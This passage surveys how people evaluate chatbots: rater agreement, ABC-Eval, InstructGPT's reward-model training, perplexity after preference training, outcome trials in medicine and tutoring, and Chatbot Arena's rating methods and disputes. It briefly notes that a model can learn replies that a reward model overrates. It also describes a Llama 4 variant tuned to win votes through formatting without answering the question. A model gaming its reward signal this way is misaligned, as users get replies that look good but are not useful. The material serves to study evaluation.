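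Rating one chatbot at a time worked badly. Workers accepted 94 per cent of the replies from a medium-sized model and 87 per cent of those from a larger one with the same fine-tuning, but when they saw both models' replies together, they preferred the larger model. Each of these rates came from only 11 to 13 conversations, so chance may explain the reversal. Careless workers may also explain it, because a worker who accepts everything gives the same ratings as one who has met a good chatbot, and the researchers could not filter these ratings as they did the others.

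Side-by-side choices have their own bias, towards the reply shown first. Workers selected the first reply 55 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent, with some selecting both. Liu and colleagues had randomised the order, so the bias favoured neither chatbot. In a study that always showed the same chatbot first, the bias could be mistaken for a small improvement.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers that used people to judge longer texts, all from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found that researchers very rarely calculated the sample size they needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) adds that the size of a model's advantage varies from one prompt to another, which the standard sample-size formula ignores. It argues that spreading judgements differently over the prompts cannot make up for having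 too few.

### Counting faults instead of rating quality

A developer who sees a 3 out of 5 for consistency can't tell from it what went wrong. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, therefore replaced such ratings with yes-or-no questions about each reply. Their method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), began with 16 labels. Some mark faults, such as contradicting itself, contradicting its partner, repeating information, ignoring what the user said, getting a fact wrong or violating common sense. Others mark neutral or desirable behaviour, such as showing empathy or following up on the previous message. A chatbot's score on a label is the share of its replies given that label.

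The researchers developed the procedure over several trials. At first, raters had to apply four to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. The researchers then split the labels into eight smaller tasks with one to four labels each, and alpha rose to 0.49. It also rose among graduate-level raters alone, from 0.39 to 0.50, so better raters don't fully explain the improvement.

They also trained the raters. For each task, a rater labelled three specially written conversations and saw an explanation of every mistake. The third conversation was a test, and raters passed if they made mistakes on fewer than two or three replies, depending on the task. Too few Mechanical Turk workers passed and too few students took part, so the study relied on experienced raters from SurgeHQ, a data-labelling company, at about $20 an hour. Mechanical Turk workers had been offered $10, so pay may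 explain part of the difference. This screening tests whether raters apply the definitions as the researchers do, which goes further than the Dublin test of whether they can recognise gibberish.

For the main study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots of the time, including a successor to BlenderBot. The conversations averaged about 30 messages, counting both sides, which gave a chatbot more time to contradict itself than Smith and colleagues' 12-message chats did. SurgeHQ's raters then evaluated the same conversations with ABC-Eval and three other methods: Likert ratings of whole conversations, Likert ratings of each reply, and choices between two conversations. Those three methods all used the eight qualities that Finch and Choi had proposed in 2020.

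Two raters judged 100 of the conversations and agreed more on most ABC-Eval labels than on most ratings or choices. Agreement on the older methods was low. According to a later paper on the same data, alpha for Likert ratings of whole conversations ranged from 0.13 for grammar to 0.41 for informativeness, with 0.36 for consistency and 0.26 for engagingness. For side-by-side choices, it ranged from 0.10 for engagingness to 0.51 for consistency.

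To compare sensitivity, the researchers counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each question could distinguish at the 0.05 significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 choices per pair. The third column gives the total across all of a method's questions. The costs are estimates for the 400 conversations at $20 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per task | Pairs separated | Estimated cost |
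|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, whole conversation | 2.8 | 18 of 48 | $374 |
| Choice between two conversations | 4.4 | 6 of 48 | $290 |
| Likert, each reply | 19.9 | 26 of 48 | $2,658 |
| ABC-Eval, all 16 labels | 25.6 | 53 of 96 | $3,414 |

Across all its labels, ABC-Eval was about as sensitive as rating each reply, but some labels were much more sensitive. The self-contradiction label separated five of the six chatbot pairs, while each kind of Likert rating for consistency separated two and side-by-side choices separated one. The researchers then dropped the weaker labels, which cut the time to 15.2 minutes per conversation and the estimated cost to $2,023.

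Choices did worst here, although they did well in Smith and colleagues' study. The sample was too small for them, since by the formula above 32 choices can reliably detect only a win rate of about 75 per cent. A choice also records which conversation was better but not by how much, so it carries less information than two scores if raters use the scale in the same way. The SurgeHQ raters, a selected group of professionals, may have used the scale more uniformly than a changing crowd on Mechanical Turk does.

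The labels also predicted how highly the students rated their own conversations. Problems with empathy, relevance, consistency and common sense were the best predictors, while a chatbot's use of factual knowledge was a poor one. Finch and colleagues still recommend a Likert rating of the whole conversation as the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, with ABC-Eval as a supplement to identify specific faults. They tested only four chatbots, all from before October 2021, so different faults may matter in newer ones. Factual mistakes would presumably matter more in an assistant that people ask for information.

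### Changing the raters

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) tests whether a study would have reached the same result with other raters. The researchers compared ratings from four groups: the 46 students who had held the conversations, 32 SurgeHQ raters, eight students who only read the transcripts, and three chatbot developers.

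Different groups rarely gave the same conversation the same score, whether they used Likert ratings or choices, and alpha between groups was seldom above 0.5. But a developer mainly wants to know which chatbot is better, and two groups can agree on that even if one is stricter. The researchers therefore compared effect sizes. For Likert ratings, the effect size was the difference between two chatbots' averages divided by the standard deviation. For choices, it was a similar measure based on the difference in win rates.

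The effect sizes in the two student groups and the SurgeHQ group rarely differed by more than 0.2 with Likert ratings, but they differed more with side-by-side choices, so the paper recommends Likert ratings. By a rough calculation, two groups with identical tastes would still differ by about 0.14 on average with 100 conversations per chatbot, so the Likert results are close to the best that could be expected.

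This does not contradict Smith and colleagues, who measured how clearly a method separates two chatbots and how much its results vary over time. A method can give similar results across groups and still miss small differences. The developers were the exception with both methods. They saw larger gaps between the chatbots, so their effect sizes often differed from the other groups' by more than 0.4. There were only three developers, so one person's taste could account for much of that, but the result is a reason for caution when a laboratory's own staff rate its chatbots.

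### Rating someone else's conversation

Whole-dialogue choices, ABC-Eval and most transcript ratings rely on people who took no part in the conversation. In the 2023 study, agreement between the students who had chatted and the SurgeHQ raters who read the transcripts was poor, with an alpha of 0.24 for engagingness and 0.23 for overall quality. Two SurgeHQ raters agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.26 and 0.29. Liu and colleagues found more agreement on a narrower question. When expert raters marked which replies in 60 conversations were appropriate, their agreement with the participants was between 0.44 and 0.51.

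Müller and colleagues examined the problem on a larger scale in their study of film conversations. They recruited raters through Prolific in December 2025 and January 2026 and asked them to score 18 qualities from 1 to 5 as if they were the person seeking recommendations. After filtering, each conversation had four to eight raters.

Agreement was low throughout, with ordinal alpha ranging from 0.14 for humanness to 0.28 for accuracy and satisfaction. The table compares the reliability of satisfaction, usefulness and humanness with that of other qualities, making the same allowance for strict and lenient raters.

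| Quality | One rating | Average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Müller and colleagues count reliability from 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and anything higher as good. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.75 would take seven raters per conversation for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. Most studies have far fewer than 22, so outsiders' scores for the humanness of a single conversation are of little use.

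Outsiders also had trouble telling the qualities apart. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust and the intention to use the service or buy something rose and fell together, as did their ratings of accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and several others. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every answer. They advise researchers to ask about only a few qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness, and to spend the money saved on more raters.

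Humanness ratings might be more reliable for a mix of weak and strong chatbots than they were in this study. Both speakers in these transcripts were people, so the conversations probably differed little in how human they sounded. Reliability falls when the real differences between conversations are small, even if raters are just as careful. The study also had no ratings from the people who had asked for the recommendations, so even its best figure, 0.69, measures how consistently outsiders judge a conversation, not how well they understand what it was like to take part.

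## InstructGPT (2022): raters judge usefulness

Most of the chatbots described so far made small talk, and raters judged whether it was pleasant or sounded human. OpenAI's customers mostly asked its language models to write stories, suggest ideas, summarise articles and answer questions, and only 8.4 per cent of their requests were chat. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI had raters judge whether replies were useful and used those judgements to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

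GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next token of text, much of it from the internet. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story requests, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story. More requests could plausibly come next on a web page of writing exercises, but they don't help someone who wants a story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but they did not select among the replies.

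### Choosing and instructing the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or violent passages, and ranked replies to customers' requests. They also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own flagging and ranking and a writing score of about 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

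This test is far more demanding than the Dublin filter. Like other filters based on agreement, though, it may have excluded careful people whose taste differed from the researchers'.

Contractors had written instructions to look for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply follows the user's intention, uses clear language, answers the question the person meant to ask and does not ramble. The three aims can conflict, for instance when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from an assistant helping them with the task. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

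For each request, a contractor rated the overall quality of several replies from 1 to 7. The contractor also answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice, and then ranked the replies from best to worst, with ties allowed.

### Turning rankings into training

In the first of three training stages that used their work, the contractors wrote example answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of them.

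Next, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of K replies contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairwise comparisons, so four replies give six and nine give 36. Ranking is efficient because the contractor reads each reply only once, but the comparisons are not independent, since one person makes them all from the same set of replies.

The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a request and a reply and gives the reply a score. The scores translate into a prediction about what a contractor would choose:

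P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 0.73 probability that a contractor will prefer A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the contractor's choice. It is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

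In the last stage, the chatbot wrote replies to about 31,000 more requests, and the reward model scored them in place of a person. Training made high-scoring replies more probable. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, so the chatbot could learn to write replies that the reward model overrates. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the model trained on the demonstrations.

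### A small model that raters preferred to a large one

Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT in 85 per cent of comparisons. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put a few examples of good answers before each request, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. The two later stages of training the large model took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, not counting the contractors' time.

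The test requests came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. Most of these customers had written their requests for an earlier InstructGPT model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the evaluation on requests that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results.

Contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Ignoring ties, two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so agreement beyond chance was about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reward model predicted contractors' choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as the rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

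A better reward model could exceed that figure. If each contractor independently picks the majority's favourite with probability p, two contractors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would then match a single contractor about 84 per cent of the time.

To check whether InstructGPT had simply learned the habits of the 40 people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues hired other raters who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models' accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the group left out, less than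 three points lower than on the groups used for training.

Both checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned a few raters' quirks. They are weaker evidence about the wider public's preferences, because the new raters came from the same two companies. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three quarters were under 35.

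The raters also had to guess what customers wanted. They marked the intention behind 7.9 per cent of the test requests as unclear, and they never saw what customers did with the replies.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that they caused such answers by telling contractors to reward modesty about uncertain facts. Contractors may have favoured hedged replies, and the reward model then passed this preference on to InstructGPT.

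### What preference training does to perplexity

Perplexity had closely tracked people's ratings across versions of Meena, but Google had trained all of those versions only to predict text. The link had already weakened in the first stage of InstructGPT's training, when the model went through the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out demonstrations began to rise, but people's ratings of its replies kept improving. Contractors had written these demonstrations specifically as examples of good answers, so a perplexity test on better reference replies would not have solved the problem.

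Preference training then moves the model further from imitation. Suppose 60 per cent of people on a forum answer a certain question with a joke and 40 per cent with advice, and the first token shows which it will be. A model that predicts the forum perfectly gives the joke a probability of 0.6 and the advice 0.4. Its perplexity on that token is about 1.96, the lowest any model can average, and its token accuracy is 60 per cent. Raters prefer the advice, so preference training raises the probability of advice to 0.95. Someone who asks the question now gets advice 95 per cent of the time instead of 40, but the model's perplexity on the same human replies rises to about 6.2 and its token accuracy falls to 40 per cent.

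Measurements on real models go in the same direction. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers, before and after preference training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 Reddit conversations and asked each model to predict what a particular person wrote next. The later training of its models covered general instruction-following and, for some, step-by-step reasoning.

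| Model | Test text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Mixed documents | 9.9 | 13.9 | Tjuatja and Neubig |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | Mixed documents | 9.8 | 12.8 | Tjuatja and Neubig |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | Reddit | 10.7 | 13.4 | Kang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Reddit | 13.2 | 23.2 | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Reddit | 13.3 | 86.0 | Kang and colleagues |

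The first two rows give perplexity per word and the others per token, so only the change within a row is meaningful. For Llama 2, going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters lowered perplexity by 1.1, while preference training raised it by 4.1. A developer who chose by perplexity would therefore pick a model that had never learned to answer requests over the chat version. Some of the increase on Reddit may come from the set-up, because the original models continued a plain transcript while the tuned ones received instructions to play the user.

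In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested several models on nine collections of text and found that preference training raised perplexity on all nine. These included chats with assistants, which a tuned model might be expected to predict better. Training the models further on the test domains did not close the gap. The researchers also asked models to supply the last word of a story passage, which is close to measuring token accuracy on one word. The share of exact matches fell from 68.4 to 56.7 per cent for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 67.6 to 66.5 per cent for one with 70 billion.

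They argue that a model writing a long answer has to keep its next words predictable, because one odd word may lead it astray, whereas a model predicting other people's writing has to allow for everything they might say. When preference-trained models continued their own text, they gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. They also reused long phrases: across 100 answers to each of 80 requests, the most common ten-token phrase appeared, on average, in 60 per cent of a preference-trained model's answers to the same request.

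Kang and colleagues saw the same narrowing. Llama 3.1's perplexity on its own replies fell from 19.3 to 6.9 with the later training, while its perplexity on people's replies rose. Qwen3's perplexity on its own replies fell from 21.2 to 3.3.

The gap between original and tuned models appears to be growing. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of more than 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. The original models improved from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen family to the next, but the loss from later training also grew, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small and concern choices in experiments more than chat. Overconfidence in the right answers cannot fully explain the loss, because the tuned models' top choices also matched people's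 less often.

These studies establish that perplexity gets worse, but they cannot show that the replies get better because none of them had people rate the same models. The evidence for better replies comes from InstructGPT's raters. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to testing perplexity and reply quality together, though with an AI judge. It compared six original models and their chat versions on questions about economics and other subjects. Perplexity agreed well with the judge's ranking of the original models but did not reliably predict the ranking of the chat versions. Perplexity is therefore still a sensible measure while a model is learning to predict text, but a poor one for choosing between finished assistants.

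### When people use the chatbot themselves

InstructGPT's raters judged whether a reply looked useful. Raters can be wrong about that, and they can also favor a reply because it flatters them. A more direct test is to give people a task, let them use the chatbot and measure how well they do.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 1,298 people in the UK recruited through Prolific. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant.

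The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
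|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so.

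The chatbots had evidently learned the medicine, so the failure lay in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts in detail, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

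Each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of its conversations, about twice as often as participants wrote one down. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and participants had to choose among them. Only 34 per cent of the suggestions were right, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7 per cent. A rater reading the transcripts would have seen the correct condition in most of them and might well have called those replies useful.

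Neither of the usual shortcuts, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these failures. Chatbots sometimes scored above 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams on a topic where their users scored below 20 per cent. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but how well it did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

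Scoring explains part of the gap in the table. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was on the doctors' list, so a chatbot that listed more than the 1.33 conditions people named on average would have an advantage. For the course of action, which allowed only one answer, the gap is much smaller, though still clear for GPT-4o and Command R+. Participants were also imagining symptoms they did not have, so they could not notice details the scenario left out or feel any urgency.

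Data collection took place between August and October 2024, and all three chatbots are now several generations old. Newer ones would probably score higher on their own, but their users would not necessarily do better, because much of the trouble came from what people left out of their messages and which suggestions they believed.

### Test scores after AI tutoring

In education, researchers can measure outcomes without asking anyone to play a part. For example, students can use a chatbot for weeks and then take an exam without it.

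*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports randomised trials of an AI tutor called Medly in science courses for the GCSE, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Pupils who used the tutor averaged 13.95 marks on a test afterwards, compared with 11.39 for pupils who revised as usual. The difference of 2.56 marks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.39 to 3.73) is about a third of a standard deviation.

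Nearly a third of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the second, and more dropped out of the control group (33.2 per cent) than the tutored group (27.7 per cent). The trial exaggerates the tutor's benefit if the control pupils who left were mostly strong, and understates it if they were mostly weak.

Other trials show that a chatbot's effect on learning depends heavily on how students use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, describes one with 839 Turkish high school students learning maths. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group, but then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than that group on an exam without it. Students whose version had instructions to act as a tutor scored about the same as the control group. Almost any rater would have judged the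 ordinary chatbot useful during practice, since it helped students get the answers they wanted, even though they learned less.

Better design can reverse the result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved students' performance in supervised, in-person exams.

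*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring, using score gains on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. It found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning within 0.25 standard deviations of each other. That is a wide margin, equal to about three quarters of the whole effect in the GCSE trials.

### What each measure records and costs

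A rating records one person's impression of a reply or conversation. A preference records which of two replies a person likes better, but not whether either works. An outcome records what happened to the person who used the chatbot. The table compares their costs. The first two figures are based on the times Finch and colleagues measured in 2022 and their rate of $20 an hour.

| Measure | What someone has to do | Example of the cost |
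|---|---|---|
| Rating | Read a conversation and score it | 2.8 minutes, or about $0.93 |
| Preference | Read two conversations and choose | 4.4 minutes, or about $1.47 |
| Outcome on an invented case | Use the chatbot, then answer questions with known answers | £2.25 per participant in the medical study, plus the work of seven doctors |
| Outcome in real life | Use the chatbot for weeks or months, then take a test | Hundreds or thousands of students, for up to three semesters |

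Fees for the medical study came to about £2,900 for 1,298 people, or roughly £1.20 per answer, which is close to the price of a rating. The extra expense was writing realistic scenarios and getting doctors to agree on the answers. Invented cases with known answers are affordable for many of the tasks that people bring to assistants, but they don't suit tasks such as writing a story, which have no right answer known in advance.

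Real-life outcomes cost far more, partly because the effects are small compared with the differences between people. For a trial with two equal groups and the same standards as in the earlier formula for side-by-side choices, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. An effect as large as the one in the GCSE trials requires about 144 students per group, but an effect of 0.1 requires 1,568, and more if whole classes share a tutor. Two versions of the same assistant may well differ by less than that. A developer who wants to compare a dozen versions in a month therefore has to rely on ratings and preferences, and can at best check the chosen version against an outcome. Bean and colleagues recommend doing so with real users before any public release in healthcare.

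## Chatbot Arena (2023 to 2026): votes from the public

Preferences cost far less to collect than outcomes, and some people give them for free. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed chatbots the same question and vote for the better reply. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities opened the site in April 2023 as part of a group called LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's methods and its first 240,000 votes, from about 90,000 people.

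The site became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and took its present name, Arena, in January 2026. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million visitors a month and 82 million votes in total. Sales were then running at $100 million a year. The company makes money by selling evaluations, including to laboratories whose models it ranks.

### How a battle works

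In each comparison, which the site calls a battle, a visitor types any question and two models answer side by side as Model A and Model B. In the 2024 design, the visitor could continue the conversation or vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking, and visitors may vote as often as they like.

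Conversations in the 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes compared two single replies. The task resembles the per-turn choices that Smith and colleagues tested, except that visitors ask their own questions instead of playing a character. A chatbot that contradicts or repeats itself after ten messages would seldom lose votes for it.

Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the public leaderboard. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available. Developers may enter unreleased models under codenames, a practice that later caused a dispute.

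### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore gives each model a rating, R, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If A and B have equal ratings, A's chance of winning a vote is 50 per cent. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562. A's chance is then 1/1.562, so it should get about 64 per cent of the votes. A 200-point lead gives 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 per cent. InstructGPT's reward model uses the same curve on a scale where one unit equals about 174 rating points.

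Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which finds the ratings that best predict all the votes together. The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which predicts wins from ratings with the same curve but updates the ratings after every game. Chiang and colleagues switched because Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates.

Ratings can predict the result between two models that voters have never compared. If A gets 64 per cent of votes against B, and B gets 64 per cent against C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should get 76 per cent of votes against it. This reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes that a single score for each model can account for all preferences. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 64 per cent, the best-fitting ratings would be equal and would hide all three preferences.

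The minimum of 1,000 votes leaves a wide margin of error. Against evenly matched opponents, a win rate from 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 22 rating points either way. Chiang and colleagues allow for this by ranking a model below another only if the other's whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank.

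### Visitors and experts

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students judged the same replies without knowing which model wrote each one. They looked up facts online and took three to five minutes per battle.

The table gives the share of battles on which two judges agreed. The figures in brackets show roughly how often they would agree by chance, ignoring ties, if each picked GPT-4 Turbo at their actual rate but without regard to the replies.

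| Judges | Against Llama 2 | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and first expert | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Visitors and second expert | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
| The two experts | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, since visitors agreed with experts in 73 to 83 per cent of battles. But visitors and experts both preferred GPT-4 Turbo most of the time, so they would often have agreed even if their votes were unrelated. Allowing for that, a visitor's vote in one battle is little help in predicting an expert's.

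The totals are more reassuring, because visitors and experts picked the same winner in both match-ups, though the experts did so by a wider margin. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 in 81 per cent of visitors' votes and in 87 and 89 per cent of the experts'. Those shares would correspond to leads of about 250, 330 and 370 rating points. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to visitors making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

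Surge AI, whose raters worked on ABC-Eval, reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. It argues that visitors reward replies that look competent over replies that are correct. The company sells ratings by its own workers, so it stands to gain from this conclusion. The result may still be consistent with the Berkeley check, because experts and visitors will differ more often when two models are close than when one is GPT-4 Turbo and the other is much weaker.

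### Filtering votes instead of testing voters

Paid workers earn more per hour by clicking quickly, while Arena's visitors gain nothing from it. Volunteers can still give bad data, as the useless ratings in ConvAI2 showed. Arena mostly looks for bad votes after they are cast instead of planting test questions.

To find suspicious voters, Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models. If only 20 per cent of earlier voters preferred B to A, a new vote for B gets a p-value of about 0.2, which is unremarkable. Twenty such votes in a row would be suspicious, so the method combines the p-values to detect such runs. In a trial with 25 people whose input was repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary users, the stricter setting flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second.

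A test of this kind cannot easily catch someone who votes at random between two well-matched models, because honest votes on that pair also split about evenly. Random votes, like random clicking by paid workers, mostly shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. If a fifth of votes were random, a true lead of 100 points would shrink to about 79.

Votes from people who know which model they are judging could change the rankings. In July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena strengthened a filter for conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its identity, for instance by asking its name. These account for under 4 per cent of votes. Another filter limits how often the same popular question can count, which removes about 10 per cent of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

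Filters cannot make the sample of voters representative. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models, and noted that questions typed into a chat page may differ from those that arise in specialised work.

### Long answers and tidy formatting

In paid side-by-side comparisons, workers had strongly preferred longer replies. Arena's voters do too, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimates how strong the preference is. It adds four features of each reply to the Bradley–Terry model: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the model uses the difference between the two replies' values divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

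The model estimates a coefficient for each feature at the same time as the ratings. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the researchers scaled the features by their standard deviations, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56 per cent of votes between otherwise equal models, an advantage of about 43 rating points.

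Correcting for style changed the leaderboard considerably.

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |

The correction may go too far, since a longer reply is sometimes better because of its extra content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more accurate. Because their data came from ordinary votes, they could not separate the effect of length from the effect of better content, and they proposed experiments that would vary length at random.

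In April 2025 Arena extended its style correction to emoji and emotional tone. In August 2025 it suspended the default correction on its leaderboard for search-based answers, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it began counting battles that interrupt ordinary one-model chats. Voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, and Arena now corrects for both preferences.

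### Llama 4 and the private tests

A developer can also train a model to suit the voters. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they did not find the model that good.

The operators called Meta's entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. Surge AI describes the customised version responding to a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emoji, but not giving the time. Under the current rules, a developer whose model goes on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm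 in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. After examining about 2 million battles, they found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site, then published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in early 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper disclosed this.

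Picking the best of several scores favours lucky ones. If 27 identical variants each received 1,000 votes, every rating would have a standard error of 11 points. The highest rating would typically be about two standard errors above the average, so the winner would appear about 22 points better than it is. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

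Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error. They did, since the 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from this kind of chance variation.

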